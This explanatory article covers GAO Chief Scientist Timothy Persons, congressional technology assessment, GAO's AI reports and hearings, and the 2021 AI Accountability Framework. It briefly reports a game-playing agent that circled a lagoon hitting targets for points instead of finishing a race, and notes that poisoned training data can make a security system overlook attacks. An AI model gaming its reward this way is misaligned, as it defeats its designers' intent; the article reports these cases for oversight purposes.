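# Timothy Persons, Congress's Oversight of AI and GAO's AI Accountability Framework

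## Timothy Persons, GAO and technical advice for Congress

Timothy Persons was Chief Scientist of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, from 2008 to 2022. During that time, GAO published an assessment of artificial intelligence, which he testified about in 2018, and the 2021 AI Accountability Framework, a set of practices for auditing AI systems. These documents carry more weight than similar ones from a university or think tank would, because GAO's auditors have a legal right to see what federal agencies are doing and the legislators who read their reports control the agencies' budgets.

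### What GAO can and cannot do

GAO is part of the legislative branch, outside the president's chain of command. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. A ten-member bipartisan commission recommends candidates, the president appoints one with the Senate's consent, and only Congress can remove that person. In a plan for its science work, GAO (2019) reported that 97 percent of its engagement resources in fiscal year 2018 went to work that Congress had requested or a statute required. The rest went to work that the Comptroller General started on his own authority.

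The law gives GAO access to agency records that the public cannot see, including classified ones, but GAO can only recommend that an agency change a program, not order it to. The agency can reject a recommendation, or accept it and then do little. If the agency does not act, it is up to Congress to force the matter through a hearing, a statute or an appropriation.

Much of this work is auditing. An auditor starts from criteria (a law, a regulation, a recognized good practice), gathers evidence of what a program did, and reports the gap between the two. GAO publishes some of the criteria itself, such as its guide to estimating costs. In 2019 it used its expertise in cost estimating to review the Navy's Columbia class submarine, and judged the Navy's estimate overly optimistic.

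A technology assessment usually has no such benchmark, because often there is no program yet to measure. It explains a technology to legislators, including its benefits, risks and policy implications. Since 2019, GAO's assessments have also set out policy options and their trade-offs when the topic warrants it, instead of the recommendations an audit would make. For a 2019 assessment of irrigation, GAO staff built an economic model from unpublished Department of Agriculture data. They found that efficient irrigation equipment may not save water by itself, and offered Congress two options for addressing the problem. The government auditing standards that cover most of GAO's work do not apply to assessments, and review by outside experts matters more than comments from the agencies concerned.

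GAO also holds Comptroller General forums, which are meetings of invited experts. The 2018 AI assessment came out of a forum with participants from industry, government, universities and nonprofit organizations. *Science and Technology* (Persons 2019), a written statement to a House committee, describes how GAO runs expert meetings for its assessments. Staff of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine help GAO find suitable experts under a contract dating from 2001. An experienced moderator leads the discussion. GAO's staff ask the experts further questions as the work proceeds, and the experts then check the draft for technical accuracy.

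After a forum, GAO publishes a summary of the participants' views, which it does not necessarily endorse. A sentence in such a report may record the opinion of a few participants, which the official presenting it to Congress is passing on. Persons also added phrases of his own. At the hearing published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020), he cited the 2018 report for the point that AI would not clearly bring a "jobpocalypse", which was his word rather than the report's.

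### From physics to GAO

Persons trained as a physicist at James Madison University and earned a master's in nuclear physics at Emory. He worked as a radiation physicist at the University of North Carolina, then went to Wake Forest University for a master's in computer science and a doctorate in biomedical engineering. According to his official GAO biography, *Timothy M. Persons, Ph.D*, he was technical lead for research groups in quantum information and biometrics at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. He then held a senior technical post at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

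Persons joined GAO in July 2008, according to Business of Government. That fiscal year, Congress made GAO's technology assessment program permanent and let the agency spend up to $2.5 million on it, and GAO created the post of Chief Scientist. GAO had run the program as a pilot since 2002 and had completed four assessments by 2006, on biometrics at the border, cybersecurity, wildfires and cargo containers.

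### The office that Congress closed

GAO was advising Congress on technology only because Congress had shut down the agency designed to do so, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress set up OTA in 1972, and over 23 years it produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other studies. A board of House and Senate members commissioned its major work, usually at the request of committee leaders of both parties. The staff who wrote a study remained available afterward to committees and often to individual members.

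The office closed on September 29, 1995, after the new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich declined to renew its funding. Frank Lucas, a Republican who was in Congress at the time, recalled in 2019 that many in his party thought the office duplicated other sources of advice and had strayed from its nonpartisan purpose. Sean Casten, a Democrat, was a young engineer at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little when the office closed. He said the firm went on to sell federal agencies the kind of analysis that OTA had supplied free. "We just got dumber," he said of the result. Casten was describing one firm's experience, and nobody at the hearing gave a wider accounting of what the closure saved or cost.

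GAO filled the gap slowly, producing about one assessment a year from 2002 to 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts 16 over that period, while the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019) counts 18.

### A science team inside an audit agency

In 2018 the appropriators who fund the legislative branch encouraged GAO to create a new, more prominent office for science and technology. GAO launched the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) on January 29, 2019, mostly with existing staff. Persons and John Neumann ran it jointly as managing directors.

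The team had four groups. One wrote technology assessments and answered technical questions from Congress. A second audited federal science programs. A third, the engineering group, examined the cost, schedule and technical readiness of large projects. The fourth, the Innovation Lab, was new. Persons's official biography lists him as in charge of the assessment work, the engineering group and the lab, but not the program auditors.

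GAO started the team with the equivalent of 49 full-time staff. It planned to reach 70 within the fiscal year and thought it might need 100 to 140 later. In December 2019 Persons told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the team had passed 70. He gave the number as 94 in his essay *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in autumn 2020.

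Output also rose, though it is harder to say by how much. Persons wrote in the essay that the team had led 40 reports in a year and a half and contributed to more than 250. Before the reorganization, the groups that became STAA issued about 11 to 15 assessments and audits of their own a year, going by the ranges in GAO's plan. On those figures, the annual rate roughly doubled, but the newer count may also include the "Science & Tech Spotlights", two-page explainers that take a few weeks to write, compared with 8 to 16 months for an assessment.

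Through its Innovation Lab, GAO tried to use the tools it was being asked to judge. The lab's data scientists were to pilot new analytic methods and work out how auditors could apply them. In 2020 they were tracking COVID-19 data for Congress and studying how members might vote remotely. Persons told the committee that the lab would also "explore algorithmic accountability". He gave the example of an agency that buys software to sort job applicants, and asked how anyone would know that the algorithm complies with the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

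MeriTalk's *Dr. Timothy Persons* calls him the lab's founder, as did the committee's chairwoman when she introduced him, and GAO's first Chief Data Scientist, hired in October 2019, ran it day to day. Persons is the only source for larger claims. His current biography, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Dr. Timothy Persons*, credits him with quadrupling GAO's yearly science and technology output and scaling the lab "77-fold", without specifying whether that means staff, money or projects. Output could have quadrupled by 2022, but the 2020 figures fall short of that. The biography also credits him with rebuilding Congress's capacity for technology assessment. That fairly describes the growth after 2019, but the program began six years before his tenure, and he and Neumann ran the new team together.

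### Could GAO replace the old office?

Many in Congress did not think a bigger GAO team was enough. By 2019 a bipartisan group was trying to bring OTA back, and the House had passed a bill with $6 million to restart it. Senate appropriators included no money for it while they waited for a study Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on how government agencies are run.

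The Academy's five-member panel drew on interviews with 127 people, including Persons. Thomas (2019) noted in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* that only 24 of them were current congressional staff and only one, Bill Foster of Illinois, was a sitting member of Congress. Others had said they were too busy, which lent some support to the panel's view that Congress lacked the capacity to absorb the advice it already got.

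The panel scored three options on desirability (how well the option would meet Congress's needs), feasibility (how hard it would be to set up), and viability (how likely it was to last).

| Option | Desirability | Feasibility | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service | Medium | High | High |
| Create a new agency | High | Medium | Low |
| Strengthen both and add a small advisory office | High | Medium | High |

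The panel recommended the third option. The advisory office would help committees hire their own science advisers and would scan for emerging issues, while GAO would continue to do the technology assessments.

The second and third rows differ only in the last column, so the case against a new OTA depended on a forecast about politics. Supporters of the old office quickly saw this. Yuri Beckelman, an aide to Representative Mark Takano, objected that it was not the Academy's job "to decide what Congress can defend". At the December hearing, Casten asked Michael McCord, a member of the panel, for a non-political reason. McCord disputed the label, but again answered that Congress had gone 25 years without reviving the office and that a modest start was more likely to succeed. That prediction was reasonable, but it gave Congress little basis for judging which body would give better advice. The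 panel had simply assumed that a new agency would perform well.

One of two complaints the panel heard about GAO's audit culture was that auditors look back, checking conduct against standards, while an assessment has to look ahead. GAO officials replied that the agency had changed its work before, having started in 1921 by checking vouchers and taken up program evaluation in the 1970s, and that it already produced long-range models of the federal budget. Persons made much the same argument to the committee, and added that the auditing standards were in essence "the scientific method in accountancy language".

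McCord raised the other complaint, that an agency scientist may speak less freely to someone who could return as an auditor and use the conversation against the program. Neither better hiring nor GAO's history of adapting resolves this problem. The panel wanted GAO to keep its assessment staff as separate from its auditors as possible. GAO had promised to designate people who would work mainly on assessments, but it had also put them in the same team as program auditors so that each group could draw on the other's knowledge.

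Combining audits with technical advice has some merit. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA then at the National Academies, told the committee that GAO's audits, backed by technical expertise, could judge agencies' management of their programs better than an OTA study alone could. The 2021 framework, an audit tool for a new technology, is the kind of product he had in mind.

Blair was otherwise the most specific critic. He thought GAO made only modest use of outside experts compared with OTA and relied too much on internal review. He also said most of its assessments had not come from formal committee requests, and none had been requested by both parties in both chambers. The National Academy of Public Administration partly answers the first two points by describing panels of 15 to 25 outside experts who help set the scope of each assessment and review the draft. Persons responded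 to the third by saying that nearly a dozen committees requested his team's work, but he was counting requests of every kind, while Blair was talking about technology assessments.

Foster complained about access to GAO, which puts requests from committee chairs and ranking members (the senior members of the minority party) ahead of everyone else's. A junior member with a good question may therefore never get a study. GAO could offer such members briefings and technical help, but the bill Foster and Takano were sponsoring would have let any member propose a full assessment.

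Persons did not argue against reviving OTA. He said GAO's official policy was to support and coordinate with a new office if Congress created one, and that there was plenty of work for both. When Representative Bill Posey asked where the money would be better spent, Persons called it a delicate question if one body's gain was the other's loss, and said only that GAO was willing and able to do the job. He pointed out that his target of 140 staff was comparable to OTA's size when it closed. The costs were also similar. He estimated that STAA would cost about $30 million a year at full strength, while OTA's last budget was $25 million, or roughly $37 million in 2019 dollars. But STAA's 140 staff would include auditors, cost analysts and data scientists as well as people writing assessments, so the comparison somewhat overstates its capacity for assessments.

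The final spending law for 2020 left OTA without money. Technology assessment for Congress, AI included, stayed with GAO.

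## GAO's AI assessments and Persons's testimony, 2018 to 2020

GAO's first AI assessment in this period, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), began with a meeting of 21 experts that the Comptroller General hosted in Washington on July 6 and 7, 2017. GAO published the report the following March. The participants included the criminologist Richard Berk, Solon Barocas of Microsoft, staff from IBM Watson and the Toyota Research Institute, and Jack Clark of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. Five participants disclosed investments or positions that their advice might affect. GAO kept them, reasoning that the group was balanced overall and that the report would make no recommendations.

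GAO did not attribute remarks to named individuals. It used "forum participants" only when more than one person had contributed to a point. "One participant," which appears throughout the report's account of the discussion, refers to a single unnamed expert. GAO's staff based the rest of the report on interviews and published research.

The report is also relevant to Peter Blair's complaint that few GAO assessments came from formal committee requests. GAO picked the topic itself and briefed House Science Committee staff, and staff from both parties then wrote the committee's letter requesting the report.

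### Four fields where mistakes are costly

GAO concentrated on cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. Its staff wrote a profile of each area and sent the profiles to participants in advance.

In cybersecurity, GAO described a system that flags unusual behavior on a network. A human analyst labels each flagged event as normal or as a type of attack, and the system learns from the labels. In one test this approach caught 85 percent of attacks, about three times as many as software working without the labels, and cut false alarms by a factor of five. But an attacker who can add bad data to the training process can train the system to overlook an attack.

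The promised benefit of automated vehicles was safety. The Department of Transportation had tied 94 percent of crashes to a human choice or error. That figure is an upper limit on the share of crashes that removing the driver could prevent, since software also makes mistakes, particularly in rare, untested situations. If a software mistake caused a crash, investigators might be unable to trace why the software acted as it did, which would make it hard to assign fault.

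The criminal justice profile cites a simulation in which economists found that letting an algorithm help decide which defendants await trial in jail could cut jail populations by 42 percent with no rise in crime. Civil rights groups feared that software trained on past policing would send officers back to the same neighborhoods. GAO's own evidence deserves more weight than these forecasts because it comes from an audit, which found in 2016 that the FBI had done only limited testing of the accuracy of its face recognition system.

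In finance, one participant argued that lenders could use new kinds of data to assess people with little or no credit history. But a lender can break fair-lending law without intending to discriminate, and regulators told GAO that banks were holding back from using AI in lending for that reason.

### Three waves of AI

GAO explained AI using a scheme from John Launchbury's 2016 presentation for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Launchbury divided AI into three waves according to how well systems perceive, learn, abstract and reason.

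The first wave consists of rules that people write by hand. Tax software is the standard example. Programmers turn experts' knowledge of the tax code into rules, and the computer applies them. Such a program reasons well within its rules, but it cannot learn or handle problems outside the field it was written for.

In the second wave, the system derives its own rules from data. GAO's examples were voice assistants and self-driving cars. These systems can perceive and learn, but GAO judged that they had minimal ability to reason and no sense of context.

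The third wave was mostly still to come. Its systems would combine the strengths of the first two waves, adapt to new situations and explain their decisions. GAO's example was a ship that sails for months without a crew, avoiding other vessels and keeping to the sea lanes.

Launchbury's scheme only partly fits the leading models of 2026. They learn from data, which would put them in the second wave, but they also follow context through long tasks and often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Launchbury was right about which abilities would come next but less accurate about how developers would achieve them. Developers got most of the way by training learning systems on more data with more computing power, without building hand-written rules back into them. Models still use some rule-based tools, such as software that checks their mathematical proofs.

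AI systems do not yet meet GAO's standard for explanation, which was that a user should know when and why a system will succeed or fail. A 2026 model will readily generate reasons for an answer, but those reasons do not reliably describe how it produced the answer.

### What the participants proposed

The participants wanted policymakers to look at four things: data sharing, safety and security, regulation, and acceptable risk.

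Participants proposed a "safe space" where companies could pool sensitive data without exposing trade secrets. The precedent was aviation, where researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs government research centers, had credited such sharing with reducing accidents. One participant advised starting with a few manufacturers and defining which data they would share and for what purpose.

On security, one participant said that the people who build security systems do not bear the cost of a breach, and that government should therefore create a framework that divides costs and liabilities between manufacturers and users.

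The advice on regulation was to act early because the technology was changing fast, but not to set standards for automated vehicles prematurely. One participant said that market manipulation depends on intent, so it was unclear how prosecutors could charge the person who built a trading program that taught itself to manipulate prices.

The discussion of acceptable risk centered on what to compare AI with. One participant insisted on comparing it with what people do now, since requiring perfection would block useful systems. That is sensible, but the same participant admitted that nobody has a firm understanding of current practice. Another said that much of the data on how people drive is proprietary, which makes it hard to show that an automated car is safer than a human driver.

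The participants also wanted research on four subjects. One was regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms try a product on a small scale without immediately facing all the usual rules. The others were better labeled data, jobs and education, and explainable AI together with "computational ethics", meaning ways to build agreed values into software.

The written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (Persons 2018), repeats all eight headings and again credits many points to "one participant". It leaves out some of the report's more pointed ideas. One participant had wanted to require developers to test for disparate impact (worse results for a protected group) before releasing a system, with protection from liability for those who did. Some experts on criminal justice had wanted a federal body to assess the accuracy and bias of AI systems independently. An 11-page summary of a report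 several times as long has to omit some material, but these proposals were the closest to auditing.

### The hearing of June 26, 2018

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains the transcript of a joint hearing by two of its subcommittees on the state of AI and the difference between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI does a particular task, such as recognizing faces. General AI would match or exceed human intelligence across the range of human tasks. Persons appeared with Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist representing AI4ALL, an education nonprofit she had co-founded. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University was also due to testify but had a medical emergency, so the committee put his written statement in the record.

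Persons made stronger claims in his spoken statement than in his written one. He wrote that "some observers" thought general AI was unlikely for decades, but told the members that it was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all", without saying whose view that was. He also described sandboxes as "needed", though the written statement had presented them as one participant's suggestion. He added that American workers would have to learn "algorithmic auditability", a phrase that does not appear in the written statement. A member listening could easily have taken all of this for GAO's position.

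Brockman then made the case for taking general AI seriously. OpenAI defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He said that progress depends on data, computing power and algorithms, and that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. At the pace of Moore's law, the usual yardstick for improvement in computer chips, it would have grown about 12-fold. OpenAI expected the growth to last another five years on existing types of hardware. Nobody knew whether this would be enough to produce general AI, but Brockman said "we can't confidently rule it out". He wanted government to start measuring progress so that forecasts could replace intuition.

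Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on the research subcommittee, noticed the conflict and asked Brockman whether GAO was missing something. Brockman said he did not know the report well enough to judge it. He returned to the growth in computing and said that while it lasted, "we're in a fog" and confident projections were hard to make. He argued that a change on the scale of the agricultural revolution could catch people unprepared, but he did not predict that general AI would come soon.

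Lipinski turned to Persons, who first complimented "our Silicon Valley innovators who are upstarts" and agreed that computing power, data and algorithms were advancing together. But he said "many folks in the community are mildly skeptical" about how fast general AI would come. The problems were enormously complex, he said, and harder to solve than to talk about, and human intelligence was difficult to imitate when nobody had properly defined or understood it. He added that GAO's experts had also spoken of AI as a way to make people more capable, not to replace them. Lipinski, short of time, interrupted him to ask about jobs.

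The two men mostly addressed different questions. Brockman had a measured trend but no evidence that more computing would lead to general intelligence. Persons did not dispute the trend, and his point about helping people concerned how AI is used, which has little bearing on what it will be able to do. He also had little research to support his view. In written answers that the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology printed with the transcript, he acknowledged that GAO's assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI" (artificial general intelligence). His description of the community as "mildly skeptical" was an impression, and he did not say who belonged to that community.

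Bill Foster, the Illinois physicist who wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, agreed with Brockman about computing. He had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s and thought the algorithms had changed little since, but he called the difference in computing power "breathtaking". He praised GAO's choice of experts but noted that their opinions were a year old. By Brockman's figures, the amount of computing used in the largest training runs would have grown about tenfold between the forum and the hearing.

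Eight years later, Brockman's warning has held up better than Persons's forecast of "decades". A single model can now write software, prove theorems and control a robot, and developers achieved this without a settled definition of intelligence. Persons's forecast has not strictly failed, since even optimists still put general AI in the future, but the predicted dates are now much closer. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026).

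### Persons's other answers

Persons's statements about jobs were better supported. He told Lipinski that "Nobody really knows the impact" and passed on the experts' suggestion that the Bureau of Labor Statistics collect better data. He added his own hopeful argument from history, that people had feared machines since the Luddites but employment had often grown in the end. In his opening statement, he had named call center and retail workers as especially exposed in the near term. His guess about call centers looks reasonable so far. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, put that employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, though AI may not be the only cause.

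Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked how worried Congress should be about the doomsday scenarios. Persons advised being "clear-eyed about what the risks actually are" and warned against basing the agenda on science fiction. He said that risks depend on the setting, so an automated car poses different risks from a financial product. This is good advice for an auditor examining one system, but it is less help with Brockman's worry about systems that work in every setting.

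Persons was answering for GAO and properly kept to what it had studied, so his written answers gave Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, little information. Dunn asked whether anyone could guarantee against "psychopath" AIs such as Norman, which MIT researchers had deliberately trained on frightening images. Persons replied that GAO's assessment had not addressed the issue and referred Dunn to its discussion of ethics. He gave similar replies on machine empathy and on making training data more diverse. Brockman, answering the same questions, described an experiment at OpenAI, his own laboratory, in which a system playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets because that scored more points than finishing the race.

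Before the hearing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had written to the committee to ask for stronger measures. EPIC (2018) argued that Congress must create oversight mechanisms for AI and require algorithmic transparency, especially where government systems process personal data. It also wanted the White House's new committee on AI to take public comment.

EPIC's most concrete request was to amend the E-Government Act of 2002 to require disclosure of the "logic" of algorithms that profile people. The act already required agencies to publish, where practicable, assessments of how they collect, store and share personal information. The amendment would have covered what an agency's software does with that information. This would work well for a risk score that adds up a few factors, but it would be much harder to apply to the machine-learning systems that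 GAO had described as black boxes, because users cannot tell why those systems reach a decision.

### Machine learning in drug development

Persons had told the subcommittees that GAO was planning an assessment of AI in health care. By the end of 2020, GAO had published two, each paired with work by the National Academy of Medicine. The first, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2019), covered machine learning in drug development. It is dated December 2019, though GAO released it in January 2020. According to GovCIO Media's *Where Can Machine Learning Drive Efficiencies in Drug Development?*, Persons said it was requested by Representatives Greg Walden, Michael Burgess and Brett Guthrie and Senator Lamar Alexander, all Republicans.

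A new drug took 10 to 15 years to reach the market and cost between $600 million and $1.4 billion, and only about one in 10,000 of the chemical compounds tested won approval, according to GAO's *Could AI Help Create New Medicines* (2020). Companies were already using machine learning at every stage of drug development, from finding promising compounds to running clinical trials. Officials, industry representatives and academics told GAO that machine learning could cut both time and cost. GAO presented these claims as expectations, and some of the people making them had an interest in the technology.

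The main obstacle was a shortage of high-quality data. Companies and researchers also had trouble getting and sharing the data that did exist. Other obstacles were gaps in basic research, too few people with the right skills, and uncertainty about how regulators would treat the results. GAO gave policymakers six options for dealing with these problems.

Persons promoted GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* on the agency's podcast. "What we all desire is less time, less cost, more cures," he said. The goal was uncontroversial, and his statement went no further than the hopes GAO's interviewees had expressed.

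### AI in patient care

GAO published its second assessment, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, on November 30, 2020. It covered tools for hospitals and clinics. Some predict how a patient's health will develop or recommend a treatment, while others take over administrative work. GAO judged that the tools showed promise, and some were already in use, but it found six obstacles to wider adoption. MeriTalk listed these as data access, bias, scaling and integration, lack of transparency, privacy, and uncertainty over liability.

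Several of these challenges make each other worse. Developers need good medical records to build a tool, but privacy limits who can see them. If the records they get leave out some groups of patients, the tool may be less safe or effective for those patients. Scaling raises a similar problem, because a tool that works in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients and record-keeping.

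Transparency and liability are also linked. A doctor who cannot see how a tool reached its recommendation has less reason to trust it. If the patient is harmed, it may be unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer is responsible, and a cautious hospital may decide not to use the tool.

GAO again set out six policy options. Policymakers could, for example, encourage developers and health care providers to work together, create ways to share high-quality data, or help establish best practices for building and using the tools. The last option was the status quo, which meant letting existing efforts continue without intervening. Members could compare the other options with it, and GAO left the choice to them.

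## The 2021 AI Accountability Framework and how an auditor uses it

In its AI assessments, GAO told Congress what the technology could do and where it might go wrong, but an auditor could not use those assessments to check a particular agency's system. On June 30, 2021, GAO published *An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* for that purpose. It sets out 31 key practices for organizations that build, buy or run AI, each with questions to ask and procedures for checking the answers. GAO wrote it for auditors, the agencies they audit, and third-party assessors, who examine other organizations' AI.

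### Principles without a way to check them

By the end of 2020, governments had several sets of principles for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had issued five, which 46 countries eventually adopted, and the Department of Defense had its own five. In December 2020 the White House gave federal agencies nine, which included requirements that their AI be lawful, accurate, understandable and accountable. GAO found little information on how an outsider could tell whether a system met any of these principles. In AFCEA's *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, Taka Ariga, GAO's chief data scientist, said that "Thou shalt do no harm" gives program managers and data scientists too little guidance for their daily work. FedScoop reported that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, also needed a method for their own audits.

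AI is hard to audit partly because the software is often very hard to understand or kept secret by the vendor. An agency can address secrecy in the contract. GAO advised agencies to secure access to a vendor's data, models and parameters when they buy a system. Canada's government already reserved the right to test proprietary software for an audit.

Experts told GAO that most AI systems are complex and hard to analyze directly, even when the auditor has the software, the data and the trained model. One expert thought that reviewing the code could take up to five years. GAO therefore directed much of the auditor's attention to records about the model, such as those showing who made each decision, which data they used, and what their tests found.

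### How GAO built the framework

GAO worked on the framework from February 2020 to June 2021. On September 9 and 10, 2020, Comptroller General Gene Dodaro hosted a forum of 23 experts from 20 organizations, including Google, IBM, the American Civil Liberties Union and several government audit offices. Persons helped open the forum. GAO also conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications, 58 from a literature search and 10 that experts recommended.

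The staff compiled a list of practices from this material. They counted a practice as "key" only if two or more sources that were independent of each other supported it. They also used their professional judgment and sent the draft to all the forum participants for comment.

The two-source rule kept out ideas that only one expert supported, but two sources can agree on a practice that nobody has tested. GAO reported no evidence that agencies following the practices had fewer failures. It described the review of the draft as "independent validation", which overstates the review's independence, since the reviewers included the experts whose advice had gone into the draft.

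Most of the ideas behind the framework came from two older GAO publications. The Government Auditing Standards, known as the Yellow Book, require auditors to be competent and independent, and to support their findings with enough evidence of good enough quality. The Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government, or Green Book, contain 17 principles that managers use to run an agency so that it meets its objectives. These principles cover matters such as assessing risks and correcting problems. An auditor using the AI framework checks whether managers have applied this sort of control to an AI system, and gathers the same kinds of evidence as in any other audit.

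### The 31 practices

GAO grouped the practices under four principles and divided each group in two.

| Principle | Applies to | Key practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The organization | 1.1 Clear goals; 1.2 Roles and responsibilities; 1.3 Values; 1.4 Workforce; 1.5 Stakeholder involvement; 1.6 Risk management |
| Governance | The system | 1.7 Specifications; 1.8 Compliance; 1.9 Transparency |
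| Data | Developing the model | 2.1 Sources; 2.2 Reliability; 2.3 Categorization; 2.4 Variable selection; 2.5 Enhancement |
| Data | Operating the system | 2.6 Dependency; 2.7 Bias; 2.8 Security and privacy |
| Performance | Each component | 3.1 Documentation; 3.2 Metrics; 3.3 Assessment; 3.4 Outputs |
| Performance | The whole system | 3.5 Documentation; 3.6 Metrics; 3.7 Assessment; 3.8 Bias; 3.9 Human supervision |
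| Monitoring | Current use | 4.1 Planning; 4.2 Drift; 4.3 Traceability |
| Monitoring | Continued or wider use | 4.4 Ongoing assessment; 4.5 Scaling |

Governance covers what the organization wants from the system and who answers for it. Auditors check whether the goals are specific and measurable, and whether the AI does the job better than a conventional method. Managers should separate the risks that AI adds from those already present in the work. A bank, for example, faces financial crime with or without AI. One forum participant suggested that auditors collect meeting minutes to confirm that the people on the organization chart actually meet.

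For data, auditors start with provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and how it got where it is now. They also check that developers kept the training data separate from the test data, because a model tested on the examples it was trained on can score well and then do badly on new ones. Auditors also need to look at the labels. A forum participant pointed out that developers may discard an example when the people labeling it disagree, which can bias the model.

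Performance covers each component and then the system as a whole, because parts that work separately may not work together. Under practice 3.3, auditors can collect the models and code and run test cases themselves, as well as read the agency's test reports. But one forum participant warned that current testing methods might not support strong claims of robustness. If they don't, an agency could rely less on the AI, supervise it more closely, or redesign it to make it easier to test.

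The agency monitors the system for as long as it uses it, and how often it checks depends on what the system does. Software that detects phishing emails needs more frequent checks than software that recognizes objects, because scammers change their tactics and most objects continue to look the same. The agency should also decide how it will know when to retire a system. A forum participant mentioned traffic software trained on 2019 data, which might have been useless in 2020 after the pandemic cut traffic.

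### One practice in full: drift

All 31 practices have the same three layers. In practice 4.2, the top layer is a recommendation that the agency establish how much data drift and model drift it will accept.

GAO defines data drift as a change in the statistical properties of the inputs compared with the training data. The 2020 fall in traffic is an example. It defines model drift as a change in the relationship between the inputs and the predictions. This definition is a little loose, because a fixed model normally keeps giving the same prediction for the same input, while the real outcome for that input changes. For example, phrases that once marked an email as honest may become common in scams. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, data drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, and model drift is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of each outcome given the inputs.

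The difference matters when an agency plans its checks, because it can detect data drift as soon as new inputs arrive but usually has to wait for the real outcomes to detect model drift. For a prediction about a patient's health, that wait could last a year.

The middle layer consists of questions:

- Has the agency set an acceptable range for both kinds of drift?
- Did it base the range on a risk assessment, and does the range suit the use?
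- How does it detect drift?

The bottom layer tells the auditor how to check the answers. The auditor first collects the monitoring plans and any other documents that give the acceptable range of drift and explain how the agency chose it. The auditor then reviews those documents and the statistical tests to judge whether the range is appropriate for the risks, and finally interviews the people who monitor the system, such as its developers, engineers and program managers. An agency that says it watches for drift therefore has to produce the plan, the limits and the reasons for them. If drift goes outside the range, the agency may need to retrain the model.

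### Three degrees of human supervision

Practice 3.9 asks agencies to decide how closely people should supervise a system. GAO took its three broad approaches from a framework by Singapore's government:

- **Human in the loop:** The AI only advises, and a person makes the decision. A doctor may use software that recommends a cancer treatment but still chooses the treatment.
- **Human on the loop:** The AI operates while a person monitors it and can take over. Singapore's example was a driver who changes a GPS route when traffic builds up.
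- **Human out of the loop:** The AI acts and nobody can override it. GAO's example was Mayhem, the winner of a 2016 Pentagon competition, which finds and repairs software flaws without human help.

The right degree of human supervision depends on the system's purpose and on what happens if it is wrong. GAO wanted closer supervision where a decision could affect someone's civil rights. GAO wrote in a blog post promoting the framework, *Our New Framework for Artificial Intelligence (video)* (2021), that organizations could use it to "ensure that humans run the system—not the other way around". The framework itself is more permissive and allows some systems to run without human control.

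Having a person review the software's recommendations may also achieve little, because a reviewer with a few seconds for each case will probably approve whatever it recommends. GAO partly accounted for this by telling auditors to collect assessments of how the work is divided between people and the AI, and to check whether the reviewer gets accurate information that a person can interpret.

### Auditing a health-care risk score

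One of GAO's examples of AI going wrong shows how the practices work together. Health systems used a model to score patients' risk and identify those who might benefit from extra care. The model did not use race, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in a 2019 study that Black patients were at higher risk of poor health than White patients with the same score. The developers had trained the model to predict health-care spending as a proxy for need. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so their scores were too low.

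According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, replacing the proxy could have raised the percentage of Black patients getting additional help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The evidence came from one algorithm at one academic medical center, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

Suppose GAO audited a federal hospital system that used such a score. Under practice 2.4, the auditor would collect the data and ask how the developers chose their variables. GAO's printed questions focus on sensitive variables such as demographic categories. An auditor who asked only those questions would learn that the developers had left race out, and might be reassured. But the fault was in the outcome the model predicted, which was spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*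 describes this as a known case of "label bias", in which the outcome used for training is a poor substitute for the one that matters. To find it, the auditor has to ask whether spending is a suitable measure of need. Practice 1.7, which calls for comparing the technical specifications with the system's goals, leads to that question more directly.

Practice 2.7 covers bias in the data. GAO tells auditors to consider historical bias and to interview social scientists and civil liberties advocates as well as the data staff. For example, someone who knew the history of access to health care could explain why two equally sick patients might have had different medical bills. Spending records could therefore mislead an auditor about who needed help, even if they were accurate.

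Under practice 3.8, the auditor checks whether the system performs differently for different groups. An invented calculation shows why the average is not enough. Suppose a model is right for 95 percent of patients in a group that makes up 80 percent of the total, and for 80 percent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 76% + 16% = 92%

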